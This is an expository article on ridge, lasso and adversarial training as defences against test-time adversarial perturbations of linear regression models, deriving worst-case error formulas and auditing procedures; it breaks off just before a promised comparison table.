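# Ridge and other regularisation penalties as defences against adversarial inputs, and their limits

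## Linear models, shrinkage penalties and adversarial inputs

Ridge regression and the lasso fit linear models with a penalty for large weights. Statisticians developed them to steady estimates from noisy or overlapping data, and both are now standard tools. In machine learning, the same penalties have a less settled use as a defence against adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. A model with small weights responds less when its input changes, so an attacker should gain less from each change. Linear models are the easiest place to see how far this reasoning holds, because we can work out most of the answer by hand.

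### Linear models and the purpose of shrinkage

A linear model predicts a number y from d features by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the products. With the features in a vector x and the weights in a vector β, the prediction is βᵀx = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, usually plus a constant, the intercept. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) fit such models to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The d = 10 features are age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements, and y measures how far the disease has progressed.

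Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared error on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)²

Ridge regression minimises this quantity plus λ‖β‖₂², where ‖β‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. The lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ instead, where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. In both, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives least squares. The intercept is not penalised, as Columbia Public Health's *Ridge Regression* states for ridge. This is harmless here, since an attacker who changes x cannot exploit a constant.

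Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, introduced the first of these penalties to deal with features that overlap. If two features are nearly copies of each other and the outcome depends on their average, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit the data well. But 50 and −49 fit almost as well, because the two huge contributions nearly cancel whenever the features agree, and a little random error in y can move the least-squares weights from the first pair towards something like the second. Hoerl and Kennard showed that, on average, the squared length of the least-squares weight vector exceeds that of the true one by σ² Σⱼ 1/eⱼ. σ² is the variance of the random error in y, and the eⱼ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX (X being the matrix with the training inputs as its rows), which measure how much the data vary in each direction. A direction in which the data hardly vary has an eigenvalue near zero,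 so its term in the sum is very large.

Their remedy is to add a positive constant k to the diagonal of XᵀX before inverting it. With the training outcomes in a vector y, the ridge weights are (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix and k = nλ in the notation above. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, setting k = 0.1 cuts the variance of the estimate from 100σ² to about 0.83σ². It also biases the estimate, which in that direction retains, on average, only one eleventh of the true value. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a smaller expected squared distance from the true weights than least squares does, but the best k depends on the true weights, which are unknown in advance.

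Tibshirani (1996) introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* to combine the stability of ridge with a model that people could interpret. When the features are uncorrelated and share a scale, ridge multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor, whereas the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and sets weights smaller than that amount to zero. On data from prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight features. Ridge rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, but with correlated features it tends to pull their weights towards one another, which is the correction needed for the pair of weights 50 and −49.

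Both papers aim at better estimates and better predictions on ordinary data. Tibshirani gives cross-validation as one way to choose the penalty strength λ, which involves trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest error on examples held back from the fitting. This procedure does not use altered inputs, so there is no particular reason to expect the λ it selects to be right for defence.

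### Attacks, budgets and norms

The attacks considered here happen after training. The attacker knows the model's fixed weights β and adds a perturbation Δx to a new input x, so the model predicts from x + Δx. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) assume the attacker maximises the squared error, (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)², while keeping the size of Δx within a budget δ. Poisoning, which tampers with the training data, is a different threat with its own defences, such as the one in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020).

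"Size" here means a norm, and the choice of norm is an assumption about what the attacker can do. In a Euclidean attack, the limit applies to the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of Δx, so a large change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. An ℓ∞ attack may change every feature by up to δ. This suits digital images, because a change to every pixel can be too small to notice. Images also often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range. In an ℓ1 attack, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, and the attacker does best to change only one feature.

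The meaning of a budget also depends on the units of the features. A δ of 0.01 allows a one-centimetre change in a person's height if the input is in metres, but only a tenth of a millimetre if it is in centimetres. More generally, Ribeiro and Schön point out that dividing every feature by some number η and multiplying every weight by η leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes an attack with the same δ larger relative to the data by a factor of η. Any claim that a model withstands a given budget therefore depends on how its builder scaled the features.

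Measurement errors as small as these perturbations are common and usually do little harm because they mostly cancel. If a linear model has d weights of magnitude m and each feature is off by δ in a random direction, the errors in the output have random signs and typically add up to about δm√d. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight avoids this cancellation and moves the output by δmd, which is a hundred times as far with 10,000 features. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples as the result of many such small changes adding up. They demonstrated this on logistic regression, a linear model that outputs the probability of a class, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after an attack that changed each pixel by up to a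 quarter of its range, which left the digits readable to people.

The same gap appears when perturbations are measured by Euclidean length. For a linear classifier, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be longer than the average chosen perturbation by a factor of order √d before it changes the classifier's answers. In an example with d = 2,500, the factor was at least 15. Good performance on noisy data is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found that an attacker who can move the input only within a random subspace needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, where m here is the dimension of the subspace. With one per cent of the dimensions the factor is ten, and in an image the perturbation may still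 be too small to see.

What the attacker can achieve against a linear model depends on the weights through a single number. The perturbation changes the prediction by βᵀΔx. The largest such change for a perturbation of size 1 is itself a norm of β, the dual norm of the one that limits the attacker:

‖β‖* = max |βᵀΔx| over all Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ 1

For a budget δ, the largest change is δ‖β‖*. With weights β = (3, −4) and δ = 0.1, the largest changes under the three kinds of attack are as follows.

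| Attack | Dual norm of β | Worst perturbation | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: the larger of 3 and 4 = 4 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

The three answers are close with two features but can be very far apart with thousands, because the ℓ1 norm of a weight vector with d entries can be up to √d times its ℓ2 norm.

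### Standard risk, adversarial risk and adversarial training

Two averages measure how well a fitted model does. Its standard risk is the expected squared error on new, unaltered inputs, E[(y − xᵀβ)²]. Its adversarial risk is the expected squared error once the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows to each of those inputs:

E[ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)² ]

A model can have a low standard risk and a high adversarial risk. Ribeiro and Schön give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which every feature is a weak, noisy measurement of the outcome. Let the outcome y have variance 1, and let each of d features equal y/√d plus independent random error of variance 1/d. A weight of 1/√d on every feature averages out the errors and gives a standard risk of 1/d, which is 0.0001 for d = 10,000. If an ℓ∞ attacker then moves each feature by 0.001, about 7% of its standard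 deviation, the prediction shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.1. The adversarial risk is about 0.012, more than a hundred times the standard risk, whereas random changes of the same size would raise the standard risk by only 1%. As the number of features grows, the standard risk falls to zero while the adversarial risk for a fixed budget increases without limit.

The direct response is adversarial training, which fits the model to attacked data from the start. In place of the average squared error on the training examples it minimises their average worst-case squared error:

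(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖Δxᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δxᵢ)ᵀβ)²

Adversarial training is the natural alternative to a penalty, and *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) describes it as one of the most effective defences known. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) notes that it reduces to least squares when the adversary's budget is zero.

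### The informal case for a penalty

Large weights turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output, and a penalty keeps the weights small. As *Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains, every ridge solution is also the least-squares solution under a cap on ‖β‖₂, and raising λ lowers the cap. Because the Euclidean norm is its own dual, this cap also limits how far a perturbation of a given Euclidean size can move the prediction.

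The argument is strongest in the example of the two overlapping features. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.01 can shift the prediction by 0.99 if the weights are 50 and −49, by pushing the features apart, but by only 0.01 if the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Random error produced the large weights that make the model fragile under attack, so when ridge removes them, predictions on ordinary data improve as well. It is easy to see why insufficient regularisation (the general name for penalties and other devices against overfitting) was part of early explanations of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues report this view and reject it.

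Shrinkage penalties are also convenient. Ridge has a closed-form solution, the lasso is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and any common statistics package includes both. Weight decay is a close counterpart for neural networks. For linear models, penalties save less effort over adversarial training than this suggests, because adversarial training is also convex, as Ribeiro and Schön showed. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes a solver that reduces it to a series of weighted ridge fits. The saving matters more in neural networks, where adversarial training is a hard optimisation problem.

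In the example of the faint copies, by contrast, the model has not overfitted, because its weights come from the true distribution rather than from a sample. Each weight is only 0.01, but the attack succeeds because there are 10,000 of them. All the features are alike, so ridge and the lasso can only scale every weight down by the same factor. Shrinking the weights by a tenth reduces the attacker's shift from 0.1 to 0.09, but it also makes every prediction fall a tenth short of y. This raises the standard risk from 0.0001 to about 0.01 and the adversarial risk from about 0.012 to about 0.033. Adversarial training would hardly help either, because the same symmetry makes its weights equal, and the best equal weights are close to the original ones.

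A penalty strong enough to drive all the weights to zero gives a model whose output does not depend on its input, so an attacker cannot change its predictions, but they are useless. Weaker penalties give models between this one and least squares. Anyone choosing a penalty as a defence needs to know which attacks it weakens, by how much, and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. For a linear model, these effects can be calculated because the worst-case error has an exact formula.

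## Computing the worst-case error of a linear model

The dual norm gives the maximum distance an attacker can move a linear model's prediction. The resulting error also depends on how wrong the prediction already was. A short derivation combines the two into an exact worst-case error.

### The worst perturbation of a single input

Let the residual e = y − xᵀβ be the model's error on the unaltered input, and let r = βᵀΔx be the shift in the prediction caused by the perturbation Δx. The error under attack is then e − r, and the attacker wants to maximise (e − r)².

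Hölder's inequality limits r. For any two vectors,

|βᵀΔx| ≤ ‖β‖_q ‖Δx‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p = 2 goes with q = 2, and p = ∞ with q = 1, so ‖β‖_q is the dual norm ‖β‖*. An attacker with ‖Δx‖_p ≤ δ can therefore cause only shifts between −δ‖β‖* and δ‖β‖*. As a function of r, (e − r)² is a parabola with its lowest point at r = e. On this interval it is largest at the end further from e, which is the end with the opposite sign to e. Putting that value of r into (e − r)² gives

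max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δx)ᵀβ)² = (|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖*)²

The equality holds only if some perturbation reaches the end of the interval. Ribeiro and Schön, whose proof this is, give one for every p. With s = 1 for a positive residual and s = −1 for a negative one, the two main cases are:

- Euclidean attack: Δx = −s δ β/‖β‖₂
- ℓ∞ attack: Δx = −s δ sign(β), where sign(β) replaces each weight by 1, −1 or 0

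The Euclidean attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, while the ℓ∞ attacker changes every feature that has a non-zero weight by the full δ. For p between 2 and ∞, the change to feature j is proportional to |β_j| raised to the power q/p.

Neither perturbation depends on x except through the sign s, so an attacker can compute the pattern once and add it to, or subtract it from, every input. In a neural network, the worst direction varies from input to input. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on networks, therefore approximates the network as linear around each input and applies the ℓ∞ pattern to that approximation, as Ribeiro and Schön note.

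Suppose β = (3, 4), the residual is 1 and δ = 0.1. The squared error before the attack is 1. A Euclidean attacker can shift the prediction by 0.5, as with the weights (3, −4) earlier, which raises the squared error to 1.5² = 2.25. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by 0.7, which raises the squared error to 1.7² = 2.89. If the residual were zero, the same attacks would produce squared errors of 0.25 and 0.49.

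Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for essentially any convex loss, not just squared error, the attacker needs to consider only the two extreme shifts. If the loss is the absolute error, the worst case is |e| + δ‖β‖*. For a linear classifier, the attack subtracts δ‖β‖* from the margin by which the model classifies an example correctly.

### From one input to the adversarial risk

Let R be the standard risk, E[e²]. Averaging the worst-case error over new inputs and expanding the square gives

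adversarial risk = R + 2δ‖β‖* E|e| + δ²‖β‖*²

The middle term, the cross term, is the only one that needs more than the standard risk and the norm. It is never negative, and the average absolute residual E|e| is at most √R. Ribeiro and Schön use these two facts to bound the adversarial risk from both sides:

R + δ²‖β‖*² ≤ adversarial risk ≤ (√R + δ‖β‖*)² ≤ 2(R + δ²‖β‖*²)

The adversarial risk is therefore always between R + δ²‖β‖*² and twice that sum. It is near the lower end when the residuals are much larger or much smaller than the attacker's shift, and it equals twice the sum when every residual has the same size as the shift. In the example with β = (3, 4), the ratio of the adversarial risk to the sum is 2.25/1.25 = 1.8 for the Euclidean attack and 2.89/1.49 ≈ 1.94 for the ℓ∞ attack.

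The lower bound is also the exact risk against an attacker who knows the weights but not the outcome y, and who picks the sign s by tossing a coin. This attacker is equally likely to push the prediction further from y, giving a squared error of (|e| + δ‖β‖*)², or towards it and possibly past it, giving (|e| − δ‖β‖*)². The average of the two is e² + δ²‖β‖*². The cross term is therefore the extra squared error an attacker can cause by knowing whether the prediction is too high or too low.

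Bounds within a factor of two of each other are often tight enough to rank models, and they let researchers reuse known results about standard risk and norms. Ribeiro and Schön do this for models fitted to n examples with d uncorrelated features of variance 1, in the limit where both n and d are large. Suppose the true weights have a squared norm of 2 and the noise has variance 1. With half as many features as examples, their formulas give least squares a standard risk of 2 and a squared norm of 3. With ten times as many features as examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest norm. Its standard risk is about 2.9, but its squared norm is only about 0.31. Against a Euclidean attack with δ = 2, the bounds put the adversarial risk of least squares between 14 and 24 and that of the interpolator between about 4.2 and 8. The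 interpolator does worse on ordinary data but is clearly safer under this attack, and the bounds show this without a simulation of the attack.

### The exact formula for Gaussian data

The cross term depends on E|e|, which is easy to find when the inputs and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero. The residual is then Gaussian too, with standard deviation √R. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation, so

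adversarial risk = R + 2√(2/π) δ‖β‖*√R + δ²‖β‖*²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derived this formula for Euclidean attacks on uncorrelated features. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) states it for any attack norm and any correlations between the features. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak features, R was 0.0001 and the ℓ∞ attacker could shift the prediction by 0.1. The formula gives a worst-case error of 0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.01 = 0.0117, whereas the one-to-two bound only places it between 0.0101 and 0.0202.

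Some papers define adversarial risk differently, so their numbers are not comparable with these. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, compare the attacked prediction not with the observed y but with the noiseless value xᵀβ₀, where β₀ is the vector of true weights. The formula has the same form, but R becomes the average squared gap between xᵀβ and xᵀβ₀. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, explain that this definition suits an attacker who cannot see y.

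The two definitions differ by more than the variance of the noise. Suppose a model has exactly the true weights, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the attacker can shift predictions by 0.5. The attack raises the risk from 0 to 0.25 when error is measured against the noiseless value, and from 1 to 1 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 2.05 when it is measured against the observed outcome y. The extra 0.80 is the cross term, which arises because an attacker who knows y can push each prediction further from it.

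A simpler expression is nearly as good as the exact one. Replacing √(2/π) by 1 turns the formula into a perfect square, (√R + δ‖β‖*)². In another paper with the same main title, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, prove that this substitute is never below the exact risk and never more than 1.1124 times as large. They work with the noiseless definition, but the algebra is the same for both. If t is the ratio of δ‖β‖* to √R, the exact risk divided by the substitute is

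(1 + 2√(2/π) t + t²) / (1 + t)²

This is smallest at t = 1, where it equals (1 + √(2/π))/2 ≈ 0.899, and 1/0.899 is about 1.1124. So the substitute is least accurate when the attacker's shift is as large as the typical residual, and nearly exact when one is much larger than the other.

The weights that minimise the substitute therefore have an adversarial risk at most about 11% above the lowest any linear model can reach, provided the true distribution of the data is known. The exact expression is convex, as Xing and colleagues proved for Euclidean attacks and Ribeiro and Schön for ℓp attacks in general. Despite these earlier proofs, Scetbon and Dohmatob took it to be non-convex and so hard to minimise, which is partly why they proposed the substitute. The substitute is still convenient because its square root is √R + δ‖β‖*.

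On a data set, the same expression is the exact worst case for a more flexible attacker. Stefansson and colleagues consider one who can perturb some inputs more than others, as long as the squared sizes of the perturbations average no more than δ². This attacker increases the error most by making the size of each perturbation proportional to the size of the residual, so the inputs that the model already predicts worst are perturbed most. The average squared error is then exactly (root mean squared error + δ‖β‖*)², whatever the distribution of the data.

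### What a separate penalty leaves out

The expanded formula gives a mathematical reason for penalising the weights, because their squared norm is part of the error that the attacker causes. For a Euclidean attack, two of the formula's three terms are R + δ²‖β‖₂², which is what ridge regression minimises when λ = δ², except that ridge has to use the training error in place of R.

But ridge has no counterpart to the cross term, which multiplies the norm by the residuals. Because of this term, the benefit of a smaller norm depends on how well the model fits. The table shows how the worst squared error at a single input changes when the Euclidean norm of the weights falls from 5 to 4, with δ = 0.1 and the residual held fixed.

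| Residual | Worst squared error, norm 5 | Worst squared error, norm 4 | Reduction | Reduction in the ridge penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.96 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 110.25 | 108.16 | 2.09 | 0.09 |

Ridge accounts for the full effect of an attack only where the model fits perfectly, because it omits the cross term. This omission matters most for small attacks, since the cross term is proportional to δ and the squared term to δ². With Gaussian data, a standard risk of 1, a norm of 5 and δ = 0.01, the attack adds about 0.082 to the risk. The squared term accounts for only 0.0025 of that, or about 3%.

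A larger λ can make up for the missing term, but how much larger depends on the size of the residuals, which changes with λ. The lasso has a related problem under ℓ∞ attacks. Its penalty λ‖β‖₁ has the same form as the cross term 2δE|e|‖β‖₁, but λ is fixed, while the average absolute residual E|e| varies with the weights. The lasso also leaves out the squared term.

The difficulty comes from squaring the error. With the absolute error as the loss, the worst case is |e| + δ‖β‖*. The attacker adds the same amount at every input regardless of fit, so a separate penalty of δ‖β‖* accounts for the attack exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that with the squared error, adversarial training does not take the usual form of a loss plus a separate penalty.

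### Auditing a fitted regression

The formula also gives a way to check any linear regression after fitting, however its builder chose the weights. On a set of test examples, the average worst-case squared error is

mean squared error + 2δ‖β‖* × mean absolute error + δ²‖β‖*²

This calculation is exact for any data, Gaussian or not, and takes only a few lines of code. It doesn't simulate an attack, so its accuracy doesn't depend on finding a strong enough one.

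The auditor should first fix the norm and the budget, based on what an attacker could plausibly do rather than on which choice gives the smallest error. Both must apply to the features as the model receives them, after any rescaling. If an attacker can alter only some features, the dual norm should include only the weights of those features. The formula overstates the worst-case error when the attacker cannot make the worst perturbation in full, for instance because a pixel is already at its maximum or because one feature is the square of another and the two cannot move independently. It is still a valid upper bound in such cases.

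The next step is to compute ‖β‖* and multiply it by δ, which gives the largest possible shift in the prediction. This shift is worth reporting separately, in the units of the outcome, because it can be computed without test data and holds even for inputs unlike any in the training set.

The residuals should come from examples not used in the fitting. A model that fits its training data exactly has training residuals of zero, so on those data the cross term vanishes and the audit gives only δ²‖β‖*². Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that exact fitting can itself do harm under attack. They study flexible regression methods that can fit curves of any smooth shape. Some methods that fit noisy data exactly still learn at the best possible rate when there is no attacker, but in general none of them can under attack, because the attacker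 can move a new input onto a nearby training example, where the model reproduces the noise. More data can increase the harm by putting more such examples within the attacker's reach.

The last step is to report the clean and attacked errors side by side, with the variance of the outcome for comparison. A model that always predicts the mean has roughly this error, whether or not it is attacked. For example, a model with 100 features and weights of size 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ1 norm of 10. If the outcome has variance 4 and the model's mean absolute error on test data is 0.8, the report might look like this:

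| Attack | Budget δ | Largest shift in a prediction | Clean mean squared error | Attacked mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.17 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 8.2 |

Reporting only one of the two errors would be misleading, because the clean error is the same in all three rows and the attacked error cannot distinguish an accurate model that is easy to attack from a useless one that is hard to attack. The model in the table becomes worse than the constant prediction once the attacker can shift predictions by about 1.11. This shift requires a budget of 0.111 for an ℓ∞ attacker and 1.11 for a Euclidean attacker.

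A strong penalty does not remove the need for this check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports tests of kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to nonlinear functions of the inputs, on four sets of images. Stronger penalties could improve accuracy under larger attacks on images of clothing, handwritten digits and Japanese characters, but brought no consistent benefit on photographs of house numbers. No single λ was best for every data set and attack strength.

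## What a penalty guarantees, and how adversarial training of a linear model differs

A version of ridge regression without the squares is guaranteed to give the optimal weights against an adversary who tampers with the training inputs. This adversary has one budget to spread over the whole training set, whereas the attacker in the audit above has the full budget at every input. Much of the difference between ridge and adversarial training comes from this difference in budgets.

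### The classical equivalence

*Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) studies least squares when the recorded data may be wrong by a bounded amount. This is a problem in robust optimisation, which describes uncertain data by a set of possible values, not by probabilities, and looks for the solution that performs best under the worst value in the set (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*).

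Suppose the adversary replaces the matrix of training inputs X with X + Δ. The limit applies to the Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of Δ, which may be at most γ. Then for every weight vector β,

max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ γ of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ = ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + γ‖β‖₂

The two sides are equal for every β, so the same weights minimise both.

To prove this, let e = y − Xβ be the vector of training residuals. The disturbance changes it to e − Δβ, whose length is at most ‖e‖₂ + ‖Δβ‖₂ by the triangle inequality. Since ‖Δβ‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F ‖β‖₂ ≤ γ‖β‖₂, the left side cannot exceed the right. It remains to find a disturbance that reaches the bound, and this one does:

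Δ = −γ e βᵀ / (‖e‖₂‖β‖₂)

This matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its Frobenius norm is the product of their lengths, which is γ. Multiplying the matrix by β gives a vector of length γ‖β‖₂ pointing directly away from e, and subtracting that vector lengthens the residual by exactly γ‖β‖₂. If the model fits perfectly, e is zero and any vector of length 1 can replace e/‖e‖₂. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) give the same argument for more general norms in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*, and credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with the first study of the question.

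El Ghaoui and Lebret also allowed for errors in the outcomes y. They interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularisation (another name for ridge), with the advantage that the bound on the data errors determines the strength of the penalty.

Ordinary ridge squares both the loss and the penalty, which changes the meaning of the strength but not the set of possible solutions. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one condition for each problem:

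- without squares: Xᵀe = γ (‖e‖₂/‖β‖₂) β
- ordinary ridge: Xᵀe = nλβ

The conditions agree when nλ = γ‖e‖₂/‖β‖₂. Every ridge fit with non-zero weights and residuals is therefore optimal against a disturbance of the training inputs with total size γ = nλ‖β‖₂/‖e‖₂. For example, if n = 400, λ = 0.01, the weights have norm 5 and the root mean squared training error is 1, then ‖e‖₂ = 20 and γ = 400 × 0.01 × 5/20 = 1.

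The same λ gives a different γ on different data, so λ alone does not determine the guarantee. One has to fit the model before computing γ. Bertsimas and Copenhaver note that one can keep the squared loss throughout, but only with more complicated sets of disturbances.

### Other penalties and other disturbances

The lasso has a guarantee of the same kind. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that an ℓ1 penalty protects against an adversary who may change each column of X by a vector of length up to γ. Each column holds one feature's values for all the training examples, so this adversary can be thought of as corrupting each measuring instrument separately. The limit on one feature doesn't depend on the changes to the others, a property that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls "featurewise uncoupled".

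The proof is similar. If ζⱼ is the change to column j, then Δβ = Σⱼ βⱼζⱼ, whose length is at most γ Σⱼ|βⱼ| = γ‖β‖₁. The adversary reaches this bound by pointing every ζⱼ along the residual vector, with the opposite sign to βⱼ, so the residual's worst-case length is ‖e‖₂ + γ‖β‖₁. Minimising this sum is called the square-root lasso, because it uses the square root of the sum of squared residuals. Its solutions are again solutions of the ordinary lasso, with λ = 2γ‖e‖₂/n.

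Bertsimas and Copenhaver asked when such equivalences hold in general. They found that any norm h(β) can serve as the penalty when the loss is the length of the residual vector. The matching adversary can choose any disturbance Δ for which ‖Δv‖₂ ≤ γh(v) for all vectors v. The unsquared elastic net, which adds an ℓ1 and an ℓ2 penalty, protects against a feature-by-feature disturbance and a global one at the same time. Related theorems cover support vector machines, a type of linear classifier.

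If every norm is the right defence against some adversary, then having a matching adversary is no evidence that a penalty suits the problem at hand. That depends on whether the adversary resembles the real attacker.

For an attacker with a separate budget for each example, the match fails. A separate penalty still works for the absolute error, as shown earlier, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver proved that it also works if the loss is the largest residual, but not if it is the ordinary length ‖e‖₂. When the adversary may change every entry of X by up to δ, their bounds put the worst-case length between

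‖e‖₂ + δ‖β‖₁ and ‖e‖₂ + √n δ‖β‖₁

With 400 examples, the two penalties differ by a factor of 20. The correct value depends on the residuals. For Gaussian residuals and a small δ, it is close to ‖e‖₂ + 0.8√n δ‖β‖₁, but if one example accounts for nearly all of the error, it is near the value given by the smaller penalty. In some constructed examples, no penalty strength λ gives the robust solution.

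### One budget for the data set or one for each input

In the proof, γ limits the Frobenius norm of the whole disturbance Δ. In the worst disturbance, row i has length γ|eᵢ|/‖e‖₂, so each input moves in proportion to the size of its residual. In the ridge example with n = 400 and γ = 1, if all the residuals have the same size, every input moves by only 1/20 = 0.05. An attacker who can move each of the 400 inputs by 1 can produce a disturbance with a Frobenius norm of 20, so reading γ as the limit for a single input would overstate the protection by a factor of 20.

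The correction is to set γ = δ√n, where δ is the budget at each input. Squaring the robust objective and dividing by n then gives (root mean squared error + δ‖β‖₂)². This is the expression derived earlier for an attacker who can perturb some inputs more than others, and it is never below the average worst-case squared error for a fixed budget δ. A ridge fit is therefore optimal against the more flexible attacker, with a budget of

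δ = λ‖β‖₂ / (root mean squared training error)

For the square-root lasso and ℓ∞ attacks, the corresponding formula is δ = λ / (2 × root mean squared training error), where λ is the penalty strength at which the ordinary lasso has the same solution. Anyone who has chosen λ by cross-validation can use these formulas to find the budget δ for which the fit is optimal, and compare it with a real attacker's budget.

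Bertsimas and Copenhaver show a stronger version of the theorem, in which the ℓ2 penalty stays the same but γ limits the largest singular value of Δ, the most by which Δ can stretch a vector of length 1. This allows many more disturbances, including some that move every input by γ, as long as the inputs move in mutually perpendicular directions. But the attack derived earlier moves every input along the same direction β, so its largest singular value is δ√n, the same as its Frobenius norm. The stronger theorem therefore gives no extra protection against it.

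Even with the right γ, the guarantee applies only to the training inputs. A test-time attacker perturbs new inputs, on which the residuals are usually larger, especially if the model has many features and few examples. The theorem shows only that no other weights would have a smaller worst-case error on the training data, and that error may still be too large to accept.

Limiting each row of Δ separately turns robust regression into adversarial training. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) gives a short proof. The squared length of the residual vector is a sum with one term per example. When every row has its own limit, the adversary can maximise each term independently, and these maxima sum to n times the adversarial training objective. Taking a square root does not change which weights are best, so both problems have the same solutions.

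### A family with the two methods at its ends

In September 2026, Stefansson and colleagues treated the shared budget and the separate budgets as the two extremes of one family. They start from distributionally robust regression, which chooses the weights that do best under the worst probability distribution within a distance δ of the training data. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary may change the inputs but not the outcomes. If it moves input i by tᵢ, the distance of order h is the h-th root of the average of tᵢʰ, and for h = ∞ it is the largest tᵢ.

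They proved that for squared error and any order h from 2 to infinity, the worst-case error is

max over t of (1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖*)², where the h-th root of the average of tᵢʰ is at most δ

This is adversarial training in which the adversary also chooses how to divide the perturbation budget among the inputs. Setting h = ∞ gives ordinary adversarial training, where every input can be perturbed by the full δ. At h = 2, the maximum is (root mean squared error + δ‖β‖*)². For ℓ∞ attacks, this is the square of the square-root lasso objective. For Euclidean attacks, minimising it is El Ghaoui and Lebret's problem with γ = δ√n.

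Orders below 2 are useless with squared error because the worst case is infinite. At h = 1, for instance, the adversary can move one ten-thousandth of the probability by 10,000δ, which uses up the budget exactly. This raises the average squared error by about 10,000δ²‖β‖*², and moving a smaller fraction further would raise it more.

Suppose there are two training examples with residuals of 1 and 3, and δ‖β‖* = 1. Adversarial training gives an average worst-case error of (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. At h = 2, the adversary shifts the predictions by 0.45 and 1.34, in proportion to the residuals, and the average rises to 10.47. An adversary with a fixed budget at each input also satisfies the limit for every smaller h, so the worst-case error for a given δ never rises as h increases. So at the same δ, the square-root lasso guards against every disturbance of the training data that ℓ∞ adversarial training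 does. It also guards against larger perturbations that an attacker with a fixed budget at each input cannot make, which makes it too pessimistic about such an attacker.

### Exact fits and zero weights

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the solutions of adversarial training with those of ridge and the lasso. A single training example shows the main difference. Suppose y = 1, ‖x‖₂ = 1, and the attacks are Euclidean. Any part of β perpendicular to x adds to the norm without improving the fit, so the best weights have the form β = ax, and the prediction is a.

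Ridge minimises (1 − a)² + λa², which gives a = 1/(1 + λ). Adversarial training minimises (|1 − a| + δ|a|)². Between a = 0 and a = 1, the expression in brackets is 1 − (1 − δ)a, which is linear in a. For δ below 1, it decreases with a, so the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the example exactly. For δ above 1, it increases with a, so the minimum is at a = 0. At δ = 1, every a from 0 to 1 is equally good.

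The table compares this solution with ridge at λ = δ², the strength suggested by the squared term of the adversarial risk.

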